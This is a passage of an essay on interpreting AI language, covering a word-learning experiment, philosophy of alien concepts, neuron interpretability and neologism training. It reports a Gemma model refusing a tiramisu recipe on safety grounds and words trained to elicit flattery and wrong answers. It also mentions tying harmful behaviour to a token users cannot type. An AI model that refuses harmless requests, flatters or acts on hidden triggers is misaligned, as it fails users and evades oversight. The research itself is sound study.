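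For each word, the learner starts with 32 possible meanings. Eight are single properties, such as "red" or "odd in number", and 24 are pairs, such as "red and fast". It then works as follows:

1. After each scene, it crosses out every meaning that does not match the speaker's use of the word. If the speaker used the word, the meaning must fit the scene, and if not, it must not fit.
2. It presents pairs of scenes that differ in just one property, to see whether the word comes and goes with that property.
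3. It tests the word on further scenes. Before each one, it records a prediction of whether the speaker will use the word.
4. It adopts a translation only if every prediction in a round of tests is right and at least one pair of scenes from step 2 made a difference.
5. It withdraws a translation that later fails a test.

The learner can choose its test scenes at random or by a rule. The rule picks the scene that divides the remaining meanings most evenly into those that fit it and those that do not.

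### ZUMU, step by step

The following run is invented but follows these rules. The learner sees four scenes and notes whether the speaker uses ZUMU:

| Scene | ZUMU? | Meanings crossed out | Meanings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| two fast red triangles | yes | the 22 that do not fit the scene | 10 |
| three fast red triangles | yes | the four that require an even number | 6 |
| one fast blue triangle | no | "triangular", "fast", "fast and triangular" | 3 |
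| one still red circle | no | "red" | 2 |

Two possible meanings are left, "red and fast" and "red and triangular". They differ on only 8 of the 32 scenes, those showing fast red circles or still red triangles. Three test scenes drawn at random will include none of these 8 about 40 per cent of the time.

This happened in one of the runs. The learner drew three random test scenes, and the speaker used ZUMU for only one of them, a fast red triangle. Both meanings fit this pattern, so the learner passed its tests and adopted "red and triangular".

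The selection rule avoids this mistake. A fast red triangle fits both meanings and a blue circle fits neither, so each scores zero. A fast red circle fits only one meaning, so it scores one. When the learner presents it, the speaker uses ZUMU, and the learner crosses out "red and triangular".

A still red triangle has the same score but leads the learner to make a wrong prediction. The learner predicts that the speaker will use a word if any remaining meaning fits, so it predicts ZUMU, but the speaker does not use it. This leaves the learner with only the right meaning, but the failed prediction prevents it from adopting that meaning in the same round. Cordella and Cappelli therefore added a second round for words that failed the first.

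Juba and Sudan objected that nobody can say how many examples a Lincos lesson needs, but in this world the minimum is easy to calculate. In the invented run, five scenes are enough to identify what ZUMU means. No method could guarantee success with four, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16 meanings and there are 32.

### Chosen questions and random ones

Cordella and Cappelli ran each version of the procedure 50 times. The table gives the average result per run for the six words:

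| Test scenes | Second round | Correct | Silently mistranslated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | no | 4.18 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| random | yes | 4.36 | 0.26 | 1.38 |
| chosen | no | 4.06 | 0 | 1.94 |
| chosen | yes | 4.72 | 0 | 1.28 |

With random test scenes and no second round, 12 of the 50 runs contained a silent mistranslation, while none did with chosen scenes. The second round then raised the number of correct translations above that of random testing, and added about six exchanges per run. The true error rate with chosen scenes could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because the test covered only 300 words (six in each of 50 runs).

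Choosing the scenes well matters more than asking more questions. A second round of random tests led to the mistranslation of ZUMU described above, because a question on which both meanings agree can't show which one the learner has understood, however many times the learner passes it.

### Traps and ties

In another experiment, Cordella and Cappelli showed learners only scenes in which a false meaning fitted as well as the true one. For ZUMU, they left out fast red circles and still red triangles. For TIN, "an odd number", they used scenes in which "still" fitted equally well. Two passive learners, which watched without testing anything, chose the false meaning in all 50 runs for each word. The full procedure started with the same scenes but could then present any others. It ruled out the false meaning in every run, after an average of 40.6 exchanges for ZUMU and 13.4 for TIN.

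The full procedure's advantage over the passive learners is smaller than it looks. One passive learner considered only single properties, so it could never have found the right meaning of ZUMU. The other narrowed the choice to the true meaning and the false one, but it had to name one of them. The two are equally simple, so the program chose between them by a fixed tie-breaking order, and the reverse order would have made this learner right every time. The full procedure could report both meanings, which did not count as a mistranslation. It never rules out the true meaning when the speaker is perfectly accurate, so under this scoring it could not have made an error.

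The harder version of the traps removed the missing scenes from the world, so no question could separate the two meanings. For ZUMU, the learner declared a tie between "red and fast" and "red and triangular" in 9 of the 50 runs and left the word unresolved in the other 41. For TIN, it could not find a useful pair of scenes that differed in one property and left the word unresolved every time. From a declared tie, the user can see which question remains open, whereas a single confident translation would hide it.

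### A speaker who makes slips

If the speaker makes no mistakes, the true meaning always survives, but a single mistake can eliminate it. Cordella and Cappelli tested this with a simulated speaker that had a fixed chance of wrongly adding or leaving out each word. They again ran the procedure 50 times at each error rate, with chosen scenes and a second round.

| Chance of a slip, per word | Descriptions without a slip | Correct translations per run | Mistranslations in all 50 runs |
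|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.72 | 0 |
| 2% | 88.6% | 3.54 | 0 |
| 5% | 74.2% | 2.38 | 4 |
| 10% | 53.1% | 1.16 | 5 |

They conclude that the procedure mostly abstains when the speaker becomes unreliable and rarely makes a mistake. That is true as a share of all words tested, but someone who relies on the finished dictionary sees only the translations the learner adopted. At the 10 per cent level, 5 of the 63 adopted translations were wrong, or about one in thirteen. At the 5 per cent level, about one in thirty was wrong.

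### Words outside the list

The learner can find a word's meaning only if that meaning is among the 32 it starts with. To see what happens when it isn't, Cordella and Cappelli added two harder words. The speaker uses NUR when a scene has more objects than the one before it, and GUMO when a scene has an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles.

The basic learner never found the meaning of either word in 30 runs. It also never mistranslated them, because the speaker's usage eventually contradicted every meaning on its list. Cordella and Cappelli then had a language model propose new meanings from the record. The program checked each proposal against all earlier scenes and then against four new predictions.

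The learner identified the hard words 18 per cent of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 made the proposals, and 72 per cent of the time when the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. It identified them every time when the proposals came from a list that the researchers had extended by hand to include the right answers. None of these versions produced a mistranslation. Most of Haiku's proposals were wrong, but the checks rejected them. The success rates also depended on the prompt and on the software that read the answers. As the researchers revised these, Sonnet's score on NUR went from 30 per cent to zero and then to about 90.

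The basic learner at least discovered that it had not understood. A receiver with no suitable concept for *Mal* might discover the same. In a world of 32 scenes, evidence against a wrong meaning soon appears, but in a richer world it might not appear for a very long time.

### From coloured shapes to "unsure"

Cordella and Cappelli acknowledge that small worlds make this kind of learning look better than it is. They did not test synonyms, words that apply to a greater or lesser degree, or a speaker that tries to deceive. "Unsure" comes in degrees, and a chatbot that expresses the same doubt differently from one reply to the next is, in their terms, a speaker who makes slips. Deception would be a more serious problem. Juba and Sudan (2009) argue in *Universal Semantic Communication II* that two parties without a common language can communicate if their goals are compatible and verifiable.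 The goals of a model that gained from a misunderstanding would not be compatible with those of the person it was talking to.

There is no answer key for a model's words about itself, so a wrong translation that passed every test would look just like a right one. The speaker's rules in the experiment were also easy to state in English, so even the "alien" words stood for ideas that any reader can grasp.

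The method of choosing questions still applies. A model's use of "unsure" might track its likely errors or merely imitate human hedging. Both readings predict the same use of the word on most questions, so an ordinary set of test questions may never separate them. Their predictions differ where people speak confidently but the model often errs, and where people hedge but the model is reliably right. A tester who had measured the model's error rate on both kinds of question could write down what each reading predicts and ask those questions first.

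This works because the tester can observe whether an answer is wrong and whether people hedge. In Cordella and Cappelli's world, the learner could observe everything, since it knew it was presenting a fast red circle. With a model, the tester chooses the question but can't see what state it produces inside the network. If some internal state arises exactly when the model is likely to be wrong, "unsure" could refer to either the state or the likelihood of error, and no choice of questions would reveal which. Researchers would have to alter the state itself, which requires its own controls. Until then, the dictionary should record a tie between the two meanings, like the one the learner declared for ZUMU when its world contained no fast red circles.

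## What AI systems share with people, and whether they have concepts people lack

Freudenthal's receiver starts with mathematics, a way of measuring time and a humanlike mind, but no words, whereas a language model uses words such as "know" and "feel" fluently but may have nothing like a humanlike mind. The doubt therefore concerns the model's use of these words to describe itself. When a model writes that a witness felt uneasy, it applies "uneasy" to a person, as the people who wrote its training text did, but when it writes "I feel uneasy", it applies the word to something that hardly any of them had in mind.

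### What text alone can teach

Lederberg's idea of simply sending the English text of *Lincos* reversed his question about Etruscan. If an interpretation can fail only by making the text inconsistent, a long enough text might eliminate every interpretation but the right one. This can't be strictly true, because the reshuffled readings of the four acquaintances never make the text inconsistent. Lederberg also hedged by requiring the readers to be "moderately (I almost said sufficiently) skilled and diligent", since a sufficiently skilled civilization would succeed by definition.

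Language models support his guess as far as fluency goes, but people dispute whether they also learn what the words mean. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and proposed to solve it by connecting some words to the world through perception and building others from them. A person who can recognize horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a definition. Freudenthal's plan was similar, but it relied on perceiving pulses and dashes.

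The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. They imagined two people, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. It can make small talk, and it can congratulate the other islander when she describes her new coconut catapult. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that no system can learn this relation from the words alone.

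The octopus story has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice does not prove understanding, but then we can no longer use their argument to predict what such a system will be unable to do. The argument also applies less directly to current models, because many of them learn from images and feedback on their answers as well as text.

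Another reply starts from the causal theory of reference. Someone who has only overheard the name "Aristotle" can still ask a question about Aristotle, because a chain of speakers links the name back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. This works well for "bear" but has an odd consequence for "unsure", because the chain leads back to human doubt. The model's "I am unsure" would then mean what it means when a person says it, and would be false if the model had no such state.

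The octopus's trouble with bears also differs from a model's trouble with its own states. A model has no contact with bears through text, but its activations are present whenever it produces a word. The text doesn't connect words to those activations, because sentences about doubt record the doubts of the people who wrote them. Later training can make such a connection. If developers reward a model for replying "I don't know" whenever its answer would have been wrong, they connect the phrase to something about the model, although they may not know exactly what.

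### Contents no human sentence expresses

These arguments are mostly about whether a model's words have their human meanings or no meaning. The words could also have meanings of their own. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community whose members are dying younger for no known reason. An AI system analyzes medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and finds what it treats as a single cause. Its examples of this cause are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The cause might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that no combination of existing words would pick out the same cases.

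In that example, people at least know what kind of word they lack, one that sorts things into instances and non-instances. Cappelen and Dever's other example is an AI system that makes maps and is free to redesign its conventions. It might mix space, time and politics in symbols that nobody can read, and then people would lack the whole form of representation.

An AI system that writes good English may still have concepts people lack. Cappelen and Dever point out that a system might produce "Lucie is high risk" and use our words to express a content of its own. We could not then translate the sentence, because a translation must have the same content, and none of our sentences would.

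They suggest two ways around this. In what they call bridging, people settle for a content of their own that corresponds closely enough, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. They also compare "ouch", which expresses pain, with "I am in pain", which reports it. The two do not mean the same thing, but someone who takes the expression as a report will usually understand well enough.

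A model's "I am unsure" might work more like "ouch" than like a report. People often say "I think it's on Tuesday" to hedge a claim about the date, without meaning to describe their own minds. If a model's "I am unsure" is also a hedge, reading it as a report adds a claim about the model's state. Reading "ouch" as a report is harmless because we know that people who say it are usually in pain, but we don't know whether a model that says "I am unsure" is usually in a corresponding state.

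The alternative to bridging is integration, in which people acquire the new content themselves. Suppose the system flashes a red light whenever it detects a feature unfamiliar to people. People could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever consider this too easy, because it lets people talk about the feature without learning anything about it. They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as a patient can use a medical term with the meaning doctors give it. But patients rely on doctors because doctors know more about the subject, and it is unclear whether an AI system has knowledge in the relevant sense.

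### Whether an untranslatable language is a language

Donald Davidson, whose principle of charity tells interpreters to assume that speakers are mostly right, argued in 1974 that the idea of an untranslatable language makes no sense. He reasoned that we recognize noises as speech by working out what some of them mean, so any evidence that nobody could ever interpret them would be equally good evidence that they weren't speech.

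Davidson was nearly as sceptical about languages that we could translate only in part. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word differently from us. We decide which by relying on the other things he says that we already understand and agree with. Without that background, we could not tell a strange concept from an ordinary mistake.

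Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might recognize activity as intelligent and see that it sorts things into categories, yet find that no human category sorts them the same way. This seems right, and Cordella and Cappelli's basic learner provides a simple example. It ran out of possible meanings for NUR, even though NUR was a valid word for a scene with more objects than the one before.

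Cappelen and Dever also argue that Davidson's method might never get started with an AI system, because the method works by attributing beliefs and desires, and the system might have none. This is less convincing, since Davidson could take the absence of beliefs and desires as proof that the system has no language. Cappelen and Dever do accept some limit on what content can be attributed to a system. In one example, Alex insists that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, and that the arrangement of the rock's quartz crystals gives it this meaning. They answer that the crystals could not explain why the rock says one thing and not another. Anyone who attributes alien content to a system has to show what that content explains.

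Davidson's argument makes it unlikely that chatbots use English words with entirely alien meanings. Chatbots give correct directions, summarize contracts and fix computer programs, so they and people agree about a great deal. Against this background of agreement, a few words could still turn out to mean something different when chatbots use them. The argument leaves open whether "unsure" is one of those words.

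Some philosophers still argue that AI systems differ more thoroughly from people. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues that these models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. Shane Denson had earlier objected, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, that Davidson's criticism applies to any such separate world. Matti Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks languages with a radically unfamiliar structure are possible but hard to recognize. A language whose sentences consist of two names, such as "Socrates Plato", looks alien until we learn that it means "Socrates is Plato". Ordinary-looking sentences could also have an alien structure because of how a system processes them. Eklund calls this speculation, and sees no reason why a general-purpose learner could not acquire the structure of English.

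### Whether different networks organize the world alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks organize the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If very different networks do organize the world in the same way, that is some reason to expect that people do too.

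Researchers cannot compare the activations of two networks number by number, because the numbers play different roles in each. Instead they use a set of captioned photographs and give the captions to a language model and the pictures to a vision model. For each item, they list the *k* other items whose activations are closest to it in each network, and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

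With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated networks would score about 1 per cent by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap and a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) both rose as language models improved. CKA compares the similarities between all the items, not just the closest ones.

But CKA also rises for reasons that have nothing to do with shared concepts, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain. Networks with more numbers per layer get higher scores even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and found the threshold *τ* that a shuffled score rarely exceeds. They then replaced each score *s* with

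(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

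Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may remove too much. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute such losses to taking the best match over all layers. When they instead compared fixed layers at the middle and end of the networks, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether distances also match across networks.

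It is hard to say what AI systems share with people partly because we first have to decide what counts as the same. If two networks count as alike whenever some linear transformation turns one's activations into the other's, the test can be too easy to pass. A layer with 4,096 numbers can represent 1,024 items as linearly independent points, and some linear transformation will always map such points exactly onto those of any other network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that convergence in this loose sense is nearly trivial. Newman raised the same objection to Russell, that a relation with the right structure is bound to exist.

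Networks can also resemble each other because engineers build them alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks, whose weights are still random, had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. A high score is therefore possible without any learning. The gap between the two scores may be weak evidence about concepts, since CKA is sensitive to a network's size and design. The paper also reports that models agreed more in how they represented a question than in how they reasoned towards an answer.

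*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but says there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on. The evidence on shared neighbours that has held up makes it more likely that models and people group visible things such as dogs and bridges in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they draw the boundaries between groups in the same places. We also learn little from it about "unsure", because nothing connects a person's doubt with a model's internal state the way the same dog connects a photograph with its caption.

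### Neurons with one main job

Other researchers look for concepts inside a single network. The activation of a neuron, one unit of the network, is a single number, while a direction combines the activations of many neurons. For years researchers considered most neurons hopeless to interpret. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

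In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that this was largely a misreading. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons branch out during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

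*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words).

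In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

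A clear description of each neuron would not make a whole model easy to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A state such as uncertainty might depend on thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear description.

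Injections and probes usually work with directions, which may not match single concepts as neatly. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little packing in neurons but does expect it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks when he injected it at four different strengths. A researcher who tested that direction at only one strength would have labeled it with one task and missed the other three. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated one.

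### Why a label does not make a human concept

The model's concepts may not be human ones even if Cammarata's estimate is right and people can label nearly every neuron. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The label "John" is accurate, but it names a spelling the two share, and no ordinary concept covers both. Similarly, what the "do it yourself" neuron does makes sense only to someone who knows how it developed.

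People also decide how finely to divide a neuron's responses into concepts. Cammarata says his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make the same point about treating a neuron's responses as a single concept. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. People will call it a *Titanic* neuron if they ignore the weak responses, but might call it a neuron for the age of steam if they include them.

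The problem of "plus" and "quus" also applies to labels. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" applies to things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. Until that date, a researcher studying a neuron for "grue" would label it "green". The 95 per cent accuracy of the neuron descriptions is only limited evidence against such mistakes, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships", for example, would also distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from passages about tax law. As in the experiment with 32 scenes, the useful test cases are those that fit one rival label but not another.

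The method of reading a model can also favour human labels. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons contribute using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Its readouts are tokens from the model's vocabulary, so if a model had a concept with no word, the J-lens would return the nearest words, and the result might look like a slightly untidy human concept.

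### Concepts people could learn and concepts they could not

People often have no word for something, and this is usually harmless. A person can immediately understand "more objects than in the previous scene" without having a word for it. The "do it yourself" neuron is a similar case, since a short explanation of how it developed is enough to make sense of it. People lack these concepts only because they had no reason to form them.

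Other concepts may have no short definition, but people could still learn them from examples, as chess grandmasters have learned concepts from a chess program. The cause that links patients, birds and weather might be like this. If epidemiologists studied enough cases and got feedback on their guesses, they might learn to recognize new cases reliably before they could say what the cases had in common.

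A more extreme case is a concept too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. Eklund observes that some words like "grue" might be too strange for people to learn in practice, although they would still be of a familiar kind, applying to some things and not to others. If a category had ten thousand exceptions with no pattern among them, people could build a detector for it and act on the results, which is how they would use "gloobish" if all they had was the red light. They could even state true generalizations, such as that gloobish towns have higher death rates, but they could not apply the word without the detector.

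The hardest case would be a concept that belongs to a form of representation people cannot use, such as the redesigned maps. No detector could help much, because its output is only yes or no, and what the map represents might not fit a yes-or-no question. At best, people could link the concept to some human description.

Showing that people can learn a concept is easier than showing that they can't. If people study examples of how a model uses a word and then correctly predict how it applies the word to new cases, they have learned at least how to use it. If they fail, the concept may be beyond them, but the examples may also have been poor, or the model may have used the word inconsistently. Training a separate program on the same examples can help distinguish these explanations. If the program can predict the new cases and people cannot, the model used the word consistently and the examples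 were good enough to learn from, so the failure is due to the people.

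## Coining words for unfamiliar concepts

People usually invent a word when they keep running into something they can't name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and AI systems should do the same. Their premise is that models and people divide up the world differently, even where both seem to have the same concept, such as sentiment or good code. Some of the new words, or neologisms, would teach a model exactly what people mean by something, while others would give people names for the model's own concepts.

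They also think a new name makes wishful thinking less likely. Researchers found a neuron whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded them that the neuron's category might differ from ours. For the same reason, an invented word for a model's doubt would be less likely to mislead people than "unsure".

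Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that English may already be able to describe anything, given enough words, but argue that nobody could easily talk about houses, or build words such as "houseboat", if they had to define "house" every time. This argument from convenience doesn't help with Cappelen and Dever's alien contents, which no English description expresses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also admit that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it, and recommend starting with concepts just beyond what the learner already knows.

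In one of their first trials, the researchers tried to capture a concept of the model's own. Gemma, a Google language model, wrote several answers to each question and scored them out of five. The researchers then trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma scored the results 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4, but the word had taken on some meaning. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not this word, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

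### Training a single word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed the method further. A language model begins by looking up an **embedding** for each token, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. The method gives the model one more of these lists:

1. Freeze all the model's existing numbers.
2. Add a new token, and copy its embedding from some unrelated word.
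3. Collect questions and add a request that contains the new token, such as "Give me a ~short answer". Pair each question with one answer that shows the intended behaviour and one that does not.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the token makes the first kind of answer more likely.
5. Ask the model what the new word means.

The label "~short" is for the researchers' convenience, since the network receives only the embedding. Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours in a small version of Gemma. They trained each word on 2,100 items, made by sampling 700 questions three times each, and tested it on 100 other questions. A stronger model wrote the target answers, and ordinary answers served as counterexamples.

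If *E* is the new embedding, *x* a question with its request, *y*⁺ the target answer and *y*⁻ the counterexample, training looks for

```
the E that minimizes the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)
```

The loss *L* depends on how training has changed the probability of each answer. Let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of the answer's present probability divided by its probability before training. Then

```
L = −log σ( β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] )  −  log σ( β r(y⁺) )
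```

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *β* is a constant. The first term shrinks as the target answer gains on the counterexample. That could happen while both became less probable, so the second term rewards making the target answer itself more probable.

The training set resembles one of Freudenthal's quasi-general definitions without the rules, since it contains only instances and non-instances. The non-instances seem to help. With a simpler loss that used only the target answers, the words achieved 70 per cent of the intended effect on average, compared with 92 per cent for the full method. The effect of the word for "use 'like' as often as possible" fell from 103 per cent to 30 per cent.

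A Lincos receiver, however, has to work out a meaning from examples, while here an algorithm adjusts the embedding until the behaviour fits. In another experiment, closer to Lincos, Hewitt and colleagues left the embeddings unchanged, put ten examples with good and bad answers into the prompt, and told the model to learn the word "~foo" from them. Across five behaviours, the small Gemma model achieved 46 per cent of the intended effect, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro achieved 96 and 86 per cent. A capable model can evidently learn a word from a few examples when the concept is familiar.

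### Asking the model what the word means

A model's account of a new word could be pure invention. Hewitt and colleagues therefore put the account in place of the word in the original request and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same, a check they call **plug-in evaluation**. They express each result as a share of the distance between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples:

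```
share of gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)
```

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the short training answers averaged 90. With the new word, Gemma's answers were about 55 words long, which closed 105 per cent of the gap.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
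| short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| a single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

The model had never been given a description of any of these words, so 83 per cent is a striking result, but the descriptions were partly Gemini's. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, then had Gemini condense the answers into one instruction, so Gemini could draw on the style of the answers as well as their content. In the case of "like", Gemma described answers that dwell on "individual elements", in sentences full of "like", and Gemini's instruction recommended using "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this recommendation came from Gemma's style, in which case Gemma displayed the meaning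 of the word without stating it.

Another problem is that, in some cases, Gemma's synonyms may have described the new word's starting embedding rather than what training had added to it. For the "like" word, Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". These have nothing to do with saying "like", but the researchers had copied the word's starting embedding from "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" closes 27 per cent of the gap.

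This does not always happen. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers. They started both of their words from "general". One word produced answers suitable for schoolchildren, and the model gave synonyms for it such as "childlike", "uncomplicated" and "simple". The other produced short answers, and the model gave "brief" and "succinct". None of these synonyms is close to "general", so they must reflect the training.

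Their results also show that a new word adds little when English already has a good description. The word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8 per cent. For the schoolchildren's answers, the plain instruction did better, closing 85.7 per cent compared with 69.2 per cent for the word.

### The curious case of "lack"

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma give one-sentence answers. Their most surprising synonym for it, "lack", came from an informal experiment in which they asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply included "lack" and wrongly described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu consisted of little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."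 "Lack" also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

They call "lack" a **machine-only synonym**, an expression that has the same effect on a model as the new word, though the two seem unrelated to people. The name is slightly too strong. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, and "lack" closed only about 65 per cent of the gap to that length. Asking for "a text answer" closed 60 per cent, while asking for "a record answer" changed nothing. Nobody tested the same requests on people, who might also reply curtly when asked for a "lack answer". Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so the second model is not a fully independent check.

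"Lack" may also be a more reasonable gloss than it looks, because every one-sentence answer in the training set also lacked detail, examples and qualifications. The set contained no counterexamples in this experiment, so the word could have meant either "in one sentence" or "with most things left out". Asking for a single sentence of two hundred words would help to separate the two meanings, because such an answer would leave out very little.

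### The same effect without the same meaning

Plug-in evaluation shows that two expressions have a similar effect on whatever the researchers measure, but their meanings can still be very different. The word for wrong answers was trained on answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed but otherwise normal, yet the description that Gemini compiled from Gemma's replies called for a randomly chosen word or "a random string of characters". That description closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word itself did, because the model that judged the answers gave gibberish very high marks for wrongness.

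Asking for the capital of France shows the difference. "Lyon" fits the meaning the researchers intended, while "banana" fits the description. The judge's score doesn't distinguish between the two, just as a random test scene in Cordella and Cappelli's experiment didn't distinguish "red and fast" from "red and triangular". Plug-in evaluation would be a stronger test if researchers chose questions for which the rival meanings call for different answers, and then read the answers.

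A correct description can also fail the evaluation because the model is bad at following it. The new word for long answers closed only 36 per cent of the gap, so even a perfect description of it might do no better.

### From commands to names

A word that appears only in "Give me a ~short answer" might trigger a behaviour without working like an ordinary word. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by using their words in other sentences. After training on the one fixed request, five of the words were 75 per cent effective in reworded requests and 52 per cent effective when a request combined two of them. Training on varied and negated requests raised these figures to 96 and 76 per cent. The words can therefore be used like ordinary words to some extent, and can be negated with "not".

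Gemma could read the new words but could not produce them, just as Freudenthal's receiver could not reply to him. It therefore still could not use "~short" to describe one of its own answers. Hewitt and colleagues had left the new tokens off the list from which the model chooses its output. Park and colleagues removed this restriction but did not train their model to say the new words. When they asked it to describe the schoolchildren's answers, it produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", which they guess were failed attempts at the new word.

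Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, supplied what was missing. Their purpose was different, since they wanted to tie harmful behaviour to a word that users could not type, but they needed the model to know the word well. They gave each new token a second list of numbers, which lets the model output it, and trained both lists with questions about sample answers:

- What is the distinctive behaviour in this answer?
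- Does this answer contain ~word?
- Which of these two answers contains more ~word?
- Which change would remove the ~word from this answer?

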